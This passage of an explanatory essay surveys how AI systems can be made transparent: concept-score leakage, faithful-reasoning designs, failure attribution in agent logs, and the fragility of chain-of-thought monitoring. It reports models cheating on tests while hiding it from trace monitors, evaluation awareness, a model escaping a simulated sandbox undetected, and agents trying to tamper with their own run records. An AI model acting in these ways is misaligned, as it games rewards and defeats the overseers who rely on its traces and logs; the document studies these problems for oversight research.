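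A concept score such as 0.83 can carry information about more than the concept it is named for. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contained no fours or fives. A second network then predicted from those scores whether each digit was odd or even. The true answer to both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

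The scores were useful because they were never exactly zero. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the score for "is a 4" also reflects the general shape of the digit. The researchers trained the first network before the second existed, so nobody had rewarded it for passing on extra information.

Training both networks together made the leak worse. In another experiment, a system had to determine whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but its bottleneck had room for only two of them. A network given the true yes-or-no values of those two scored 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The system reached 0.999 with its learned scores, because the scores labelled with the first two numbers also carried information about the third.

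Rounding every score to yes or no reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a good deal about an image, much as a player of Twenty Questions can identify an object from answers that each reveal little. A log in words is also a sequence of discrete choices, usually a far longer one, so it could carry extra information in the same way.

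Researchers are still studying leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says that it often happens in training because it improves accuracy, and concludes that it obscures the model's reasoning from human overseers to the extent that it occurs. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses information theory to measure it. Not everyone wants to eliminate it, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) shows. A defender could point to the experiment with three numbers, where the system would have made more mistakes without the leak. If the list of concepts is incomplete, designers have to choose between a less accurate system and one whose scores don't quite match their labels.

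### Separating selection from inference

With language models, a bottleneck can be made of sentences. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) of DeepMind split each step of reasoning between two models. Suppose the question is whether a nail conducts electricity, and the system has a numbered list of facts. The selection model receives the question and the facts, and picks two facts by number, "A nail is made of metal" and "Metal conducts electricity." The inference model receives only these two sentences and writes the conclusion that a nail conducts electricity. The system adds this conclusion to the list. Another model then decides whether there is enough information to answer the question, and if not, the cycle repeats. If the system runs out of steps, it answers "Unknown".

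The selection model can't make up a convenient fact because it can only point to sentences, and the inference model can't slant its conclusion towards a particular answer because it doesn't see the question. Despite these restrictions, the design was more accurate than the baselines on logic and science questions. In an earlier version, by Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, a model with 7 billion weights outperformed one with 280 billion weights on a set of ten logic tasks.

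The restriction suits problems whose relevant facts can be listed. It requires several model calls per step, and more if the system searches among alternative chains of reasoning, as the later version did. The selection model still receives the question, so it could pick an answer first and then choose facts that lead to it. The log would then show a valid argument but not why the system made that argument instead of another.

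Developers of later reasoning models instead trained a single model to select facts, draw conclusions and write its answer in one long text. This approach works for problems that don't come with a list of facts, but it doesn't keep those steps separate.

### Programs that a solver runs

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu and colleagues (2023) used ordinary software instead of the language model to produce the final answer. The model translates a question into a program, with English comments that explain its parts, and the software runs the program. For two travellers who each pay £214 for a flight and £30 for a bag, the program might multiply 2 by the sum of 214 and 30, and the software would return £488. Changing the 30 to 40 in the program would change the answer to £508.

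This ties the answer to the program more firmly than any arrangement of language models could, since anyone can inspect the solver and run it again. But the solver skips the program's comments, so a comment can be false without affecting the answer.

The design did better than ordinary reasoning traces on nine of ten sets of problems, which covered arithmetic, planning, questions that need several facts, and family relationships. The relative gain was 21.4% on family relationships and between 3.4% and 6.3% on the other kinds of problem. The design's main limitation is that a solver can only work on problems that fit a formal language, which excludes questions such as whether an apology sounds sincere.

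Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation remains opaque. A model could work out £488 in its activations and write a program that consists only of that number. The answer would depend entirely on the program, but a reader couldn't learn from the program how the model had reached the number. A reader would probably notice such a crude case, but would find it harder to notice that a model had left the bags out of the sum because a planted hint favoured the cheaper total.

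A looser form of the technique spread widely. Models routinely write code or use a calculator while answering, but the result goes back into the prompt, which still contains the question, and the model writes the final answer itself. The model can misread or disregard the result, or ask for the wrong calculation. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), four open models given a calculator for school mathematics problems had success rates ranging from 29% to 85%.

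### Subquestions in separate contexts

The Ought researcher who defined authentic reasoning wanted it to be complete and to cause the conclusion. To enforce both, Ought broke tasks into steps that don't share the wider context. A model that answers "How long does the train take?" without being told why anyone is asking can use only what is in the question. If the step needs another fact, someone has to write it into the question, where a reader can see it. Ought also avoided training the whole chain on its final results, because that could reward steps for passing hidden information. It expected this approach to handle more complex tasks than lengthening a single trace would.

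Ought recorded each substep's input and output so that its developers could see where things had gone wrong. One example task was to find out whether a medical study had used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested this kind of isolation in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. One model call split a question into simpler subquestions, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined the answers. The researchers compared this method with an ordinary trace and with a version where the model wrote and answered the subquestions in one continuous text. They used tests like those of Lanham and colleagues, and also checked how far a misleading prompt could sway the answer.

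Answering subquestions in separate contexts gave much better results on these tests than an ordinary trace, but it kept only some of the accuracy that a trace adds over answering immediately. Some loss is expected, because a subquestion can be ambiguous without its surroundings. For example, "How long does the train take?" has no good answer if the cities aren't named.

The last call still sees the original question, so the design is not a full bottleneck. If that call can answer the question without the subanswers, it might ignore them. The model that writes the subquestions can also influence the result through which ones it generates.

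Ought built much of its work on decomposition into Elicit, a tool for searching and summarising research papers, which became a separate company in 2023. Many agent systems now send subtasks to other agents with separate contexts, usually to save context space or to work in parallel. These agents often receive long instructions, share files and search the web, so their logged messages are not a bottleneck on the information they use. Investigators then have to work out afterwards which messages mattered.

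### Finding the step that went wrong

One way to check whether labelled modules and recorded messages make a system transparent is to try to identify the mistake in a failed run from its log, a task researchers call failure attribution. Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the first widely used test of it, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Experts had labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than guessing.

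Newer models do considerably better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave the raw logs to Claude Opus 5, and then had the same model turn each log into a graph before looking for the mistake. The graph links an earlier piece of work to a later one that reused it in a way connected with the failure. The model works backwards from the failure and shifts the blame to an earlier step only if the raw log confirms the link.

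| Runs | What the model used | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically assembled teams | Raw log | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| Automatically assembled teams | Graph and log | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Hand-built systems | Raw log | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Hand-built systems | Graph and log | 63.8% | 29.3% |

For hand-built systems, the improvement in finding the step amounts to four runs out of only 58. The log's layout mattered more for weaker models. Just grouping consecutive entries by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's score for finding the step in automatically assembled teams from 20.6% to 48.4%.

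These links resemble what Chalmers calls reason logging, but a model infers them from the text afterward. Nobody has tested whether removing the earlier step would change the later one.

### What the log left out

Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, developers couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from the log. If an agent searches for the wrong year, for example, its output alone doesn't show whether it misread its instructions or the instructions were wrong.

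One study collected 220 failures with complete records and the means to run each system again. A model that could look through the full records identified the step responsible for the failure 30% of the time and the responsible agent 66% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 17% and 54%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to see whether a change there would have helped, raised the score for finding the step to 33%. All of these figures come from tests in which the model had the correct answer to the original task, and it did worse without that answer.

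The gain from rerunning is small for the only one of these methods that tests causes directly. *Verifying the Verifiers* also gave some AI judges access to a working system, in this case to classify failures in software tasks. The access helped some models more than others. The best judge could run code and tests, and came close to the level of agreement between people. Weaker judges tended to blame the task when the agent was at fault, and made up plausible defences for the agent.

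A log meant to explain failures should record each module's inputs as well as its outputs. This is easy in a system with bottlenecks, because the log already contains the inputs.

### Does every failure have a decisive step?

The question itself is part of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues blame the step at which failure became inevitable, given each agent's role. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check it, lets it through, they blame the checker. By that rule, if the travel assistant's search program returned yesterday's price and a fare checker was supposed to catch this, the decisive step would be the checker's, though a developer might reasonably prefer to fix the search program.

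In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experienced engineers independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three engineers marked 16%, and only one engineer marked 56%. They disagreed partly because they had different ideas of the right approach, such as whether the agents should have searched the web before writing code. The researchers argue that models score low because the tests accept only one answer. When they ranked steps by how many engineers had marked them and compared this with a ranking from several attempts by a model, the models did far better than chance.

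That explains part of the problem, but probably not all of it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 among three annotators on the critical step in customer service runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement fell to 0.67 on coding runs, which were about four times as long. These annotators had to identify the critical error, while the engineers marked every step they thought was at fault, which leaves more room to disagree. Agreement seems to depend on the task, the length of the log and what people have to look for.

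Naagarajan and Streif used replay instead of human opinion to find the decisive step in a failure. Their agents changed bookings or orders in a database and succeeded if they left it in the correct state. After each change, a program checked whether the correct actions could still produce that state. The decisive step was the first change that made this impossible. Of 596 failures by one model, only 66 had such a step. In the rest, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a person while the task was still possible.

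For those failures, the test labels the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. On three of the sets of runs, a rule that always picked the last step, without reading anything, was right between 67% and 96% of the time and beat every method tested. On Who&When's hand-built systems, the same rule was right only 12% of the time, which was still better than the best result in the original study.

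The share of failures with a decisive step varies greatly, from 2% for the same model's retail tasks to 36% for its airline tasks and 87% for GPT-4.1 on telephone company tasks. Where the share is low, searching for a faulty entry is largely misdirected, because the agent failed by not doing something, and the log has no entry for that.

### Tests with planted errors

To label the step that caused a failure without relying on opinion, *Who&When Pro* replays the first part of a successful run exactly, then introduces an error at a chosen step. This produced 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test keeps only errors that turn success into failure, so the labelled step did cause the failure.

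Planted errors can be easy to spot from cues unrelated to the mistake itself. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two text systems in this test that record the agents' reasoning. They trained a simple classifier that scored each step by its words, without comparing it with other steps. It found the planted error in 95% of runs for one system and 100% for the other. GPT-4.1, given whole runs from the second system, found the error in 59% of them. A mistake such as claiming to hold a book the agent never found should be visible only by comparison with earlier steps, so the classifier must have been using other cues, apparently differences in the use of common words such as "already" and "now".

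In the second system, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped at the error in 310 of 311 runs, because of how the test resumed each run. Xu and Gao trained small models on these labels, and the models scored almost 100%. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without this training fell by at most 9.

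The same study gives good evidence that reasoning traces help when a judge does read them. Without the traces, the scores of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 fell from 56–59% to below 16%. The traces contained part of the planted error, so the drop may be smaller for mistakes that agents make on their own.

Several of the best recent results come from small models trained for this task. *AgenTracer* used replay and planted errors to train a model with 8 billion weights, which beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18%. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, trained a model with 9 billion weights together with its scaffolding. It beat a much larger model by 14 points at naming the responsible agent in the failures that Chen and colleagues collected. Those failures contained no planted errors, so the trained model couldn't have gained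 its lead by recognising signs of planting. Its smaller lead on Who&When Pro is harder to interpret, because Xu and Gao found that a step's position is a strong clue to the planted error in many of that test's systems.

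## What happens to the log as models are trained and grow more capable?

Most current agents have no bottleneck. Their monitors depend on a reasoning trace that people can read. The traces are readable largely because models learned to write from human text and developers have mostly done little to change them. Further training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour, and a more capable model may need to write down less of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitorability might be fragile, and developers now have evidence that it can be lost in several ways.

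### Penalising what a trace says

Developers teach models to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. A good trace can help the model reach that result, but the model doesn't get a higher score because its trace sounds honest.

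Suppose a flaw in the tests lets the model pass by cheating, and the developers deduct a point whenever a monitor finds cheating mentioned in the trace. The average scores might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| What the model does | Score for the result | Penalty on the trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and sometimes fails | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
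| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the penalty, open and silent cheating would both score 1, so training would encourage both. With the penalty, honest work scores better than open cheating, and the model may cheat less at first. But silent cheating still scores best. If a few of the model's attempts happen to cheat without mentioning it, training will make such attempts more common, even if the model never planned to conceal anything.

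Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed both stages in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. The model often described the cheating explicitly in its reasoning traces, and GPT-4o, a weaker model, could detect it by reading them. The researchers then made GPT-4o's assessment of the trace part of the reward.

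A small amount of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its traces no longer showed its intention to cheat. A developer who tracked only the monitor's alarms would have seen them fall in both stages and might have concluded that the problem was going away.

Baker and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell when a trace has stopped being informative in this way. They suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by leaving traces out of the reward, even when a penalty based on them would improve the model in the short term. Developers who find a flaw in the tests by reading a trace can still repair the tests, which removes the reward for both open and silent cheating.

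### Google's accidental penalty

Google later produced a similar case by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

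| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the traces | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of cheating that the trace didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of cheating rose in proportion to the number of cases, every 100 cases at the start became 126 by the end. Silent cases would then have grown from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who searched the traces for suspicious words could have thought that most of the cheating had stopped. But nearly two-thirds of the cheating at the end still left some mention in the trace, so reading the traces remained worthwhile.

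In a comparable run where the traces were no longer visible to the grader, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat more whether or not anyone penalises the trace.

Hiding traces from the grader may not protect them completely. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to give harmless-looking answers could also teach it to write harmless-looking traces. Korbak and colleagues counted this indirect pressure among the threats to monitorability. A developer that keeps a promise not to train on traces may remove only the most obvious source of pressure.

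### Why hard tasks should force a model to write

Even a model with a reason to leave something out of its trace may need the trace to complete a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. If each layer can complete one such step, a model with 60 layers can complete at most 60 in one pass. A task with 300 such steps would take at least five passes, and the model would have to carry its progress between them in writing.

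This limit is the main reason to expect that a monitor could catch a complicated harmful plan, though not the kind of unwritten influence that Bürger and colleagues found in medical diagnoses.

The limit in this argument is on the number of dependent steps in a pass, which isn't the same as how hard a person finds the problem. A child may need several written lines to multiply 12 by 12, while an adult remembers 144. Similarly, a better-trained model may recall a result that an earlier model had to derive, or find a method with fewer steps.

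Developers can also raise the limit by changing the architecture. With "recurrent depth", a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces the next token. If the 60-layer model ran all its layers five times, it could complete up to 300 dependent steps without writing anything, and the argument would no longer apply to the task above. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, so researchers have to measure the limit by experiment.

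### Problems solved without written working

UK AISI tests how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. The researchers rate each problem by how long it would take a strong competition mathematics student. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the tests managed no more than about 6 minutes.

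The minutes are an estimate of difficulty, so the result doesn't mean Astra can silently do any job that takes a person 40 minutes. A competition problem is self-contained and has one correct answer, whereas an agent trying to sabotage a software project would have to read files, respond to errors and remember what it had already done. Nobody knows how well the mathematics score predicts success at such sabotage.

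The size of the jump is also uncertain. *Astra is hard to monitor* discusses an earlier UK AISI estimate of about 30 minutes, which OpenAI included in Astra's system card. UK AISI had limited time for that test and warned that the result might be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. The essay estimates that improvements in general ability would have produced a figure of 5 to 9 minutes. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, so it is hard for outsiders to repeat the test.

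But there is little doubt that models are becoming harder to monitor. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts in *Loss of Oversight*, and expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless people intervened. By December, Taylor and colleagues had concluded from tests of new models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

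If traces become less informative, monitors will have to rely more on records of actions. UK AISI tested this kind of monitoring by telling models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the figure for all runs would be about 16%.

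The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A newer model from an unnamed developer also did worse than Mythos 5.2, at 32%. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves.

### How far can models control their traces?

A model that still needs a trace might be able to choose what goes into it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented a test of this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing test with an instruction about how to write the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a particular word to the end of every sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

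The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually understood the instruction and often noted in their traces that they were breaking it, but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. One small model's score fell by more than 90% during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

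OpenAI took this as reassurance that models would also have trouble disguising their reasoning. It acknowledged it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay that way, and promised to publish the scores of future models as an early warning.

The warning came within six months. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes these scores from Astra's system card for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

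| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Comparing traces of similar length may understate the difference, because Astra tends to write less than earlier models and shorter traces are easier to control.

Cheng notes, however, that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on control than all current models. Nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. The essay suggests that Claude models used to have more control than OpenAI's because Anthropic had accidentally trained on Claude's traces. A company's training methods may therefore matter as much as a model's age or ability.

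The test measures how well a model follows instructions about its trace, such as writing it in lowercase. OpenAI uses this as a stand-in for what a model with harmful goals might do, but writing in lowercase doesn't hide any reasoning. More directly relevant evidence shows that recent models can sometimes omit revealing content from a trace when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI has no figures for how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

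Some models also write as if they expect a reader. In 96% of runs in one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July made little effort to alter their traces, but investigators of a future incident can't assume the same of newer models.

### The dispute over Astra

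OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and an argument about its traces began immediately. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes a report by The Information that a new technique, recurrent depth, had improved Astra's performance and might have made its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputed the report.

Both sides accept that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors, but they disagree about why. If a choice of architecture or training caused the change, OpenAI could reverse that choice and other developers could agree to avoid it. If greater capability alone caused the change, every developer can expect the same problem.

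OpenAI attributes the drop to greater capability. Tomek Korbak, who was first author on the 2025 warning and was working at OpenAI when Astra came out, said the cause was a jump in intelligence and denied that direct pressure on the traces or a change of architecture was responsible. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth, with minimal effect on monitorability so far, and that it did not intend for Astra to write out less of its reasoning.

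Korbak added that monitors with access to both traces and actions still work reliably. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to solve, without a monitor noticing, a mathematics problem that needed written reasoning, and the monitor always noticed. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no trace. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model carrying out a plan may need to write down many things, but not the part that gives the plan away. Bürger and colleagues' distinction between needing a trace for an answer and needing it for a particular factor supports this objection.

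The essay accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline, but argues that something else must have contributed. The decline is larger than earlier trends suggest, and nobody seems to have predicted it. In OpenAI's March study, more reinforcement learning was associated with less control, yet Astra's control increased during training. The training data may also have included many more descriptions of AI companies reading traces.

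The decline was also uneven, concentrated in tests that involved destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a model might expect a reader to object to its reasoning. Astra could be treating those subjects differently, or those tests could happen to need less written work. The essay concedes that the pattern doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation.

Neither case is conclusive. The comparison with earlier trends relies on a few models and on a mathematics score that contamination may have inflated. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim about recurrent depth unless they have a version of Astra without recurrent depth. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to train otherwise similar models with and without it and publish their scores.

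People also disagree about how serious the decline already is. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, told Mills that it was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face." OpenAI's system card states that if later models show similar losses, the company would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The essay argues that OpenAI should have less confidence now, because the same system card uses monitoring of Astra's traces as evidence that the model is well behaved. This is a strong point, because a clean trace is weaker evidence when the model needs to write less and has more control over what it writes.

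OpenAI did at least publish the decline. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Under a European Union code of practice, developers report it to the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models.

Developers also need to protect the log from the system it describes. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning was still transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered it. Developers can reduce this risk by storing logs where the agents don't have permission to change them, which is much easier than making the logs faithful.

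### Which parts of training matter?

In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which provided some of the evidence missing from the September dispute. They studied how several parts of development affect a model's ability to reason without a trace and to control the trace.

The first part is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure its success by perplexity. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the correct token at position i in a text of N tokens, then

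perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a reasoning trace. This supports OpenAI's claim that capability itself is part of the problem. The problem is hard to avoid because pretraining aims to lower perplexity.

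Some architectural changes also improved reasoning done without producing a trace, which supports the critics' concern about techniques like recurrent depth. The study doesn't measure how much each of the two causes contributed to Astra's decline. Its results suggest that a developer could slow the loss by avoiding some architectures, even if improvements in pretraining continue to cause it.

Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could both increase a model's control over its trace. The result for reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March study, in which one model almost lost that control. That model was small and trained only on mathematics, where following instructions about writing style earned no reward. Commercial models train on a much wider range of tasks, some of which may teach control as a side effect. This would reconcile the two results,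 but it is a guess.

Pachocki and colleagues describe both abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. A model that could answer a question without a reasoning trace may still write one, and a model with good control over its trace may never use that control to mislead. Even so, they conclude that reasoning traces will become less useful for monitoring as developers build more intelligent models.

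### Do shorter traces have to be worse?

Long traces are slow and expensive to produce, so developers have a commercial reason to train models to write less. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. Astra's shorter traces also seem to account for some of its decline, because they give a monitor less to read.

However, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that training for shorter reasoning doesn't always make traces less faithful or harder to monitor. They measured how well traces help observers predict a model's other answers. Their finding is plausible because, as Scalena and colleagues showed, models often keep writing after their answers have settled. Removing some of that later text could leave a monitor with almost the same information, whereas removing the plan at the beginning would take away useful information. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested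 three fairly small models, so their result doesn't show that Astra's brevity is harmless.

Developers could also lengthen traces deliberately. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes running a smaller model with more reasoning effort in place of a larger one with less. The smaller model can reach similar performance while writing down more of its work, but it uses more computing power. This is another form of the monitorability tax, and it would put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors kept using the larger model.

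### Training traces to be informative

Training on traces doesn't necessarily make them worse, even though the penalty experiments failed. Baker and colleagues penalised traces for what they mentioned, without checking whether the traces were accurate. Hase and Potts, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), instead rewarded traces that helped another model predict what the model that produced them would do.

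Their method turns the simulatability test described earlier into a training reward. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and predicts the first model's answer to a changed version of the question. The researchers reward the trace if the prediction is correct.

Suppose the original question contains a hint that a professor favours option B, and the changed version omits the hint. In a simplified case, the rewards would work like this.

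| What the model does | What the trace suggests | What the simulator predicts without the hint | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses B because of the hint | The hint decided the answer | A different answer | Yes |
| Chooses B because of the hint | The model worked out B by itself | B again | No |
| Works out B by itself | The model worked out B by itself | B again | Yes |

The model no longer benefits from leaving out a hint that affected its answer. It can earn the reward by acknowledging the hint or by no longer depending on it, and a developer would welcome either. It also can't earn the reward just by writing a trace that sounds honest, because the researchers compare the prediction with the model's actual behaviour.

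Hase and Potts tested this on models with up to 235 billion weights. Training improved a monitor's accuracy on questions with hints by 35 percentage points, and larger models benefited more. They also had a language model rewrite unfaithful traces and then trained on the corrected versions, which was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

On more general changes to the questions, the improvement was only 2 points. This large gap suggests that the models learned mainly to report the kinds of hint they were trained on. The training didn't even carry over from hints in favour of an option to hints against one. A developer who used this method would have to anticipate the influences that matter, and a monitor would still have little reason to assume that other influences were absent just because the trace didn't mention them.

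The reward may also be a poor measure of the result, because a model might learn to write whatever makes the simulator predict correctly, including cues that mean little to a person. The reward covers only the model's answers to the changed questions, so a trace could help the simulator predict those answers well and still give a false account of how the model reached them. To check for these problems, researchers would need to use different simulators, human readers, and kinds of influence left out of training.

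OpenAI has committed to keeping direct training pressure off the traces of its frontier models, which seems to exclude a method like this one. But since Astra's release, the company has been looking for ways to encourage monitorability without rewarding models for disguising their reasoning. It is considering monitors that read activations too, in case the traces can't be preserved.

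## Can a log be read from a network's activations instead?

A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on what a model writes, so it could be used on a model that answers without a reasoning trace or an image-recognition module that never produces words. It could also detect the effect of a patient's age on a diagnosis when the trace doesn't mention age. Chalmers points out that a trace can serve as a thought log only for a system that reasons in writing. If developers make another kind of system write out its thoughts, the system doesn't use that text in its work, and there is even less reason to expect the text to match the thoughts.

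In a January 2025 draft, Chalmers assessed the main methods of the time by whether they could turn activations into an open-ended thought log.

### Probes, causal tracing and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one thing in a network's activations. In one of Chalmers's examples, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations what was on each square. When researchers changed the activations for a black tile on square e4 to those for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is good evidence that the network used the information its activations contained.

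Chalmers concludes that probes can detect particular propositions but can't produce an open-ended log. Each proposition needs its own probe, trained on examples where researchers know whether the proposition is true. Such examples are easy to get for a game board but much harder for ordinary conversation. They are harder still to get for goals, because researchers rarely have independent information about a system's goals. Chalmers finds it suggestive that Feng and colleagues combined several probes to decode statements such as "Greg lives in Italy", but they had to choose the form of the statements in advance.

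Causal tracing is a way to find the part of a network that produces a known fact. Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations in different places to see which ones brought it back. Apart from the last layer, a middle layer mattered most. Researchers could retrain that layer so that the model generated text placing the tower in Rome and advising people to fly there to see it. But the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, so the method may have found something narrower than a belief. Chalmers thinks causal tracing could log facts from a prepared list, using many simulations for each fact. It can't reveal a fact that nobody thought to test, and in its current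 form it doesn't cover goals or probabilities.

Sparse autoencoders come closer to an open-ended log because nobody has to specify what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few of its many units. The largest one in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

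Chalmers suggests running such a network on every token to log the active features, and perhaps the active concepts. That log would still lack propositions and attitudes. The labels could also mislead, because a unit labelled "sycophancy" may be active whenever the model flatters someone, even if flattery isn't the model's goal.

Since Chalmers's draft, researchers have trained language models to write sentences about activations. These sentences can express a whole proposition, and sometimes an attitude, without anyone preparing a list first. This removes the main limitation of the older methods but makes errors harder to spot, because a language model can write something plausible about almost anything.

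### From activations to text and back

Nobody has a set of activations with correct descriptions to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) by training two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and produces an estimate of the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a close match and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error.

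The researchers measure the match as a share of variance. If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, then

share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. One whose squared errors were a quarter as large as those from guessing the average would score 0.75. The natural language autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The score compares lists of numbers, so these results don't mean that 60–80% of the sentences were true.

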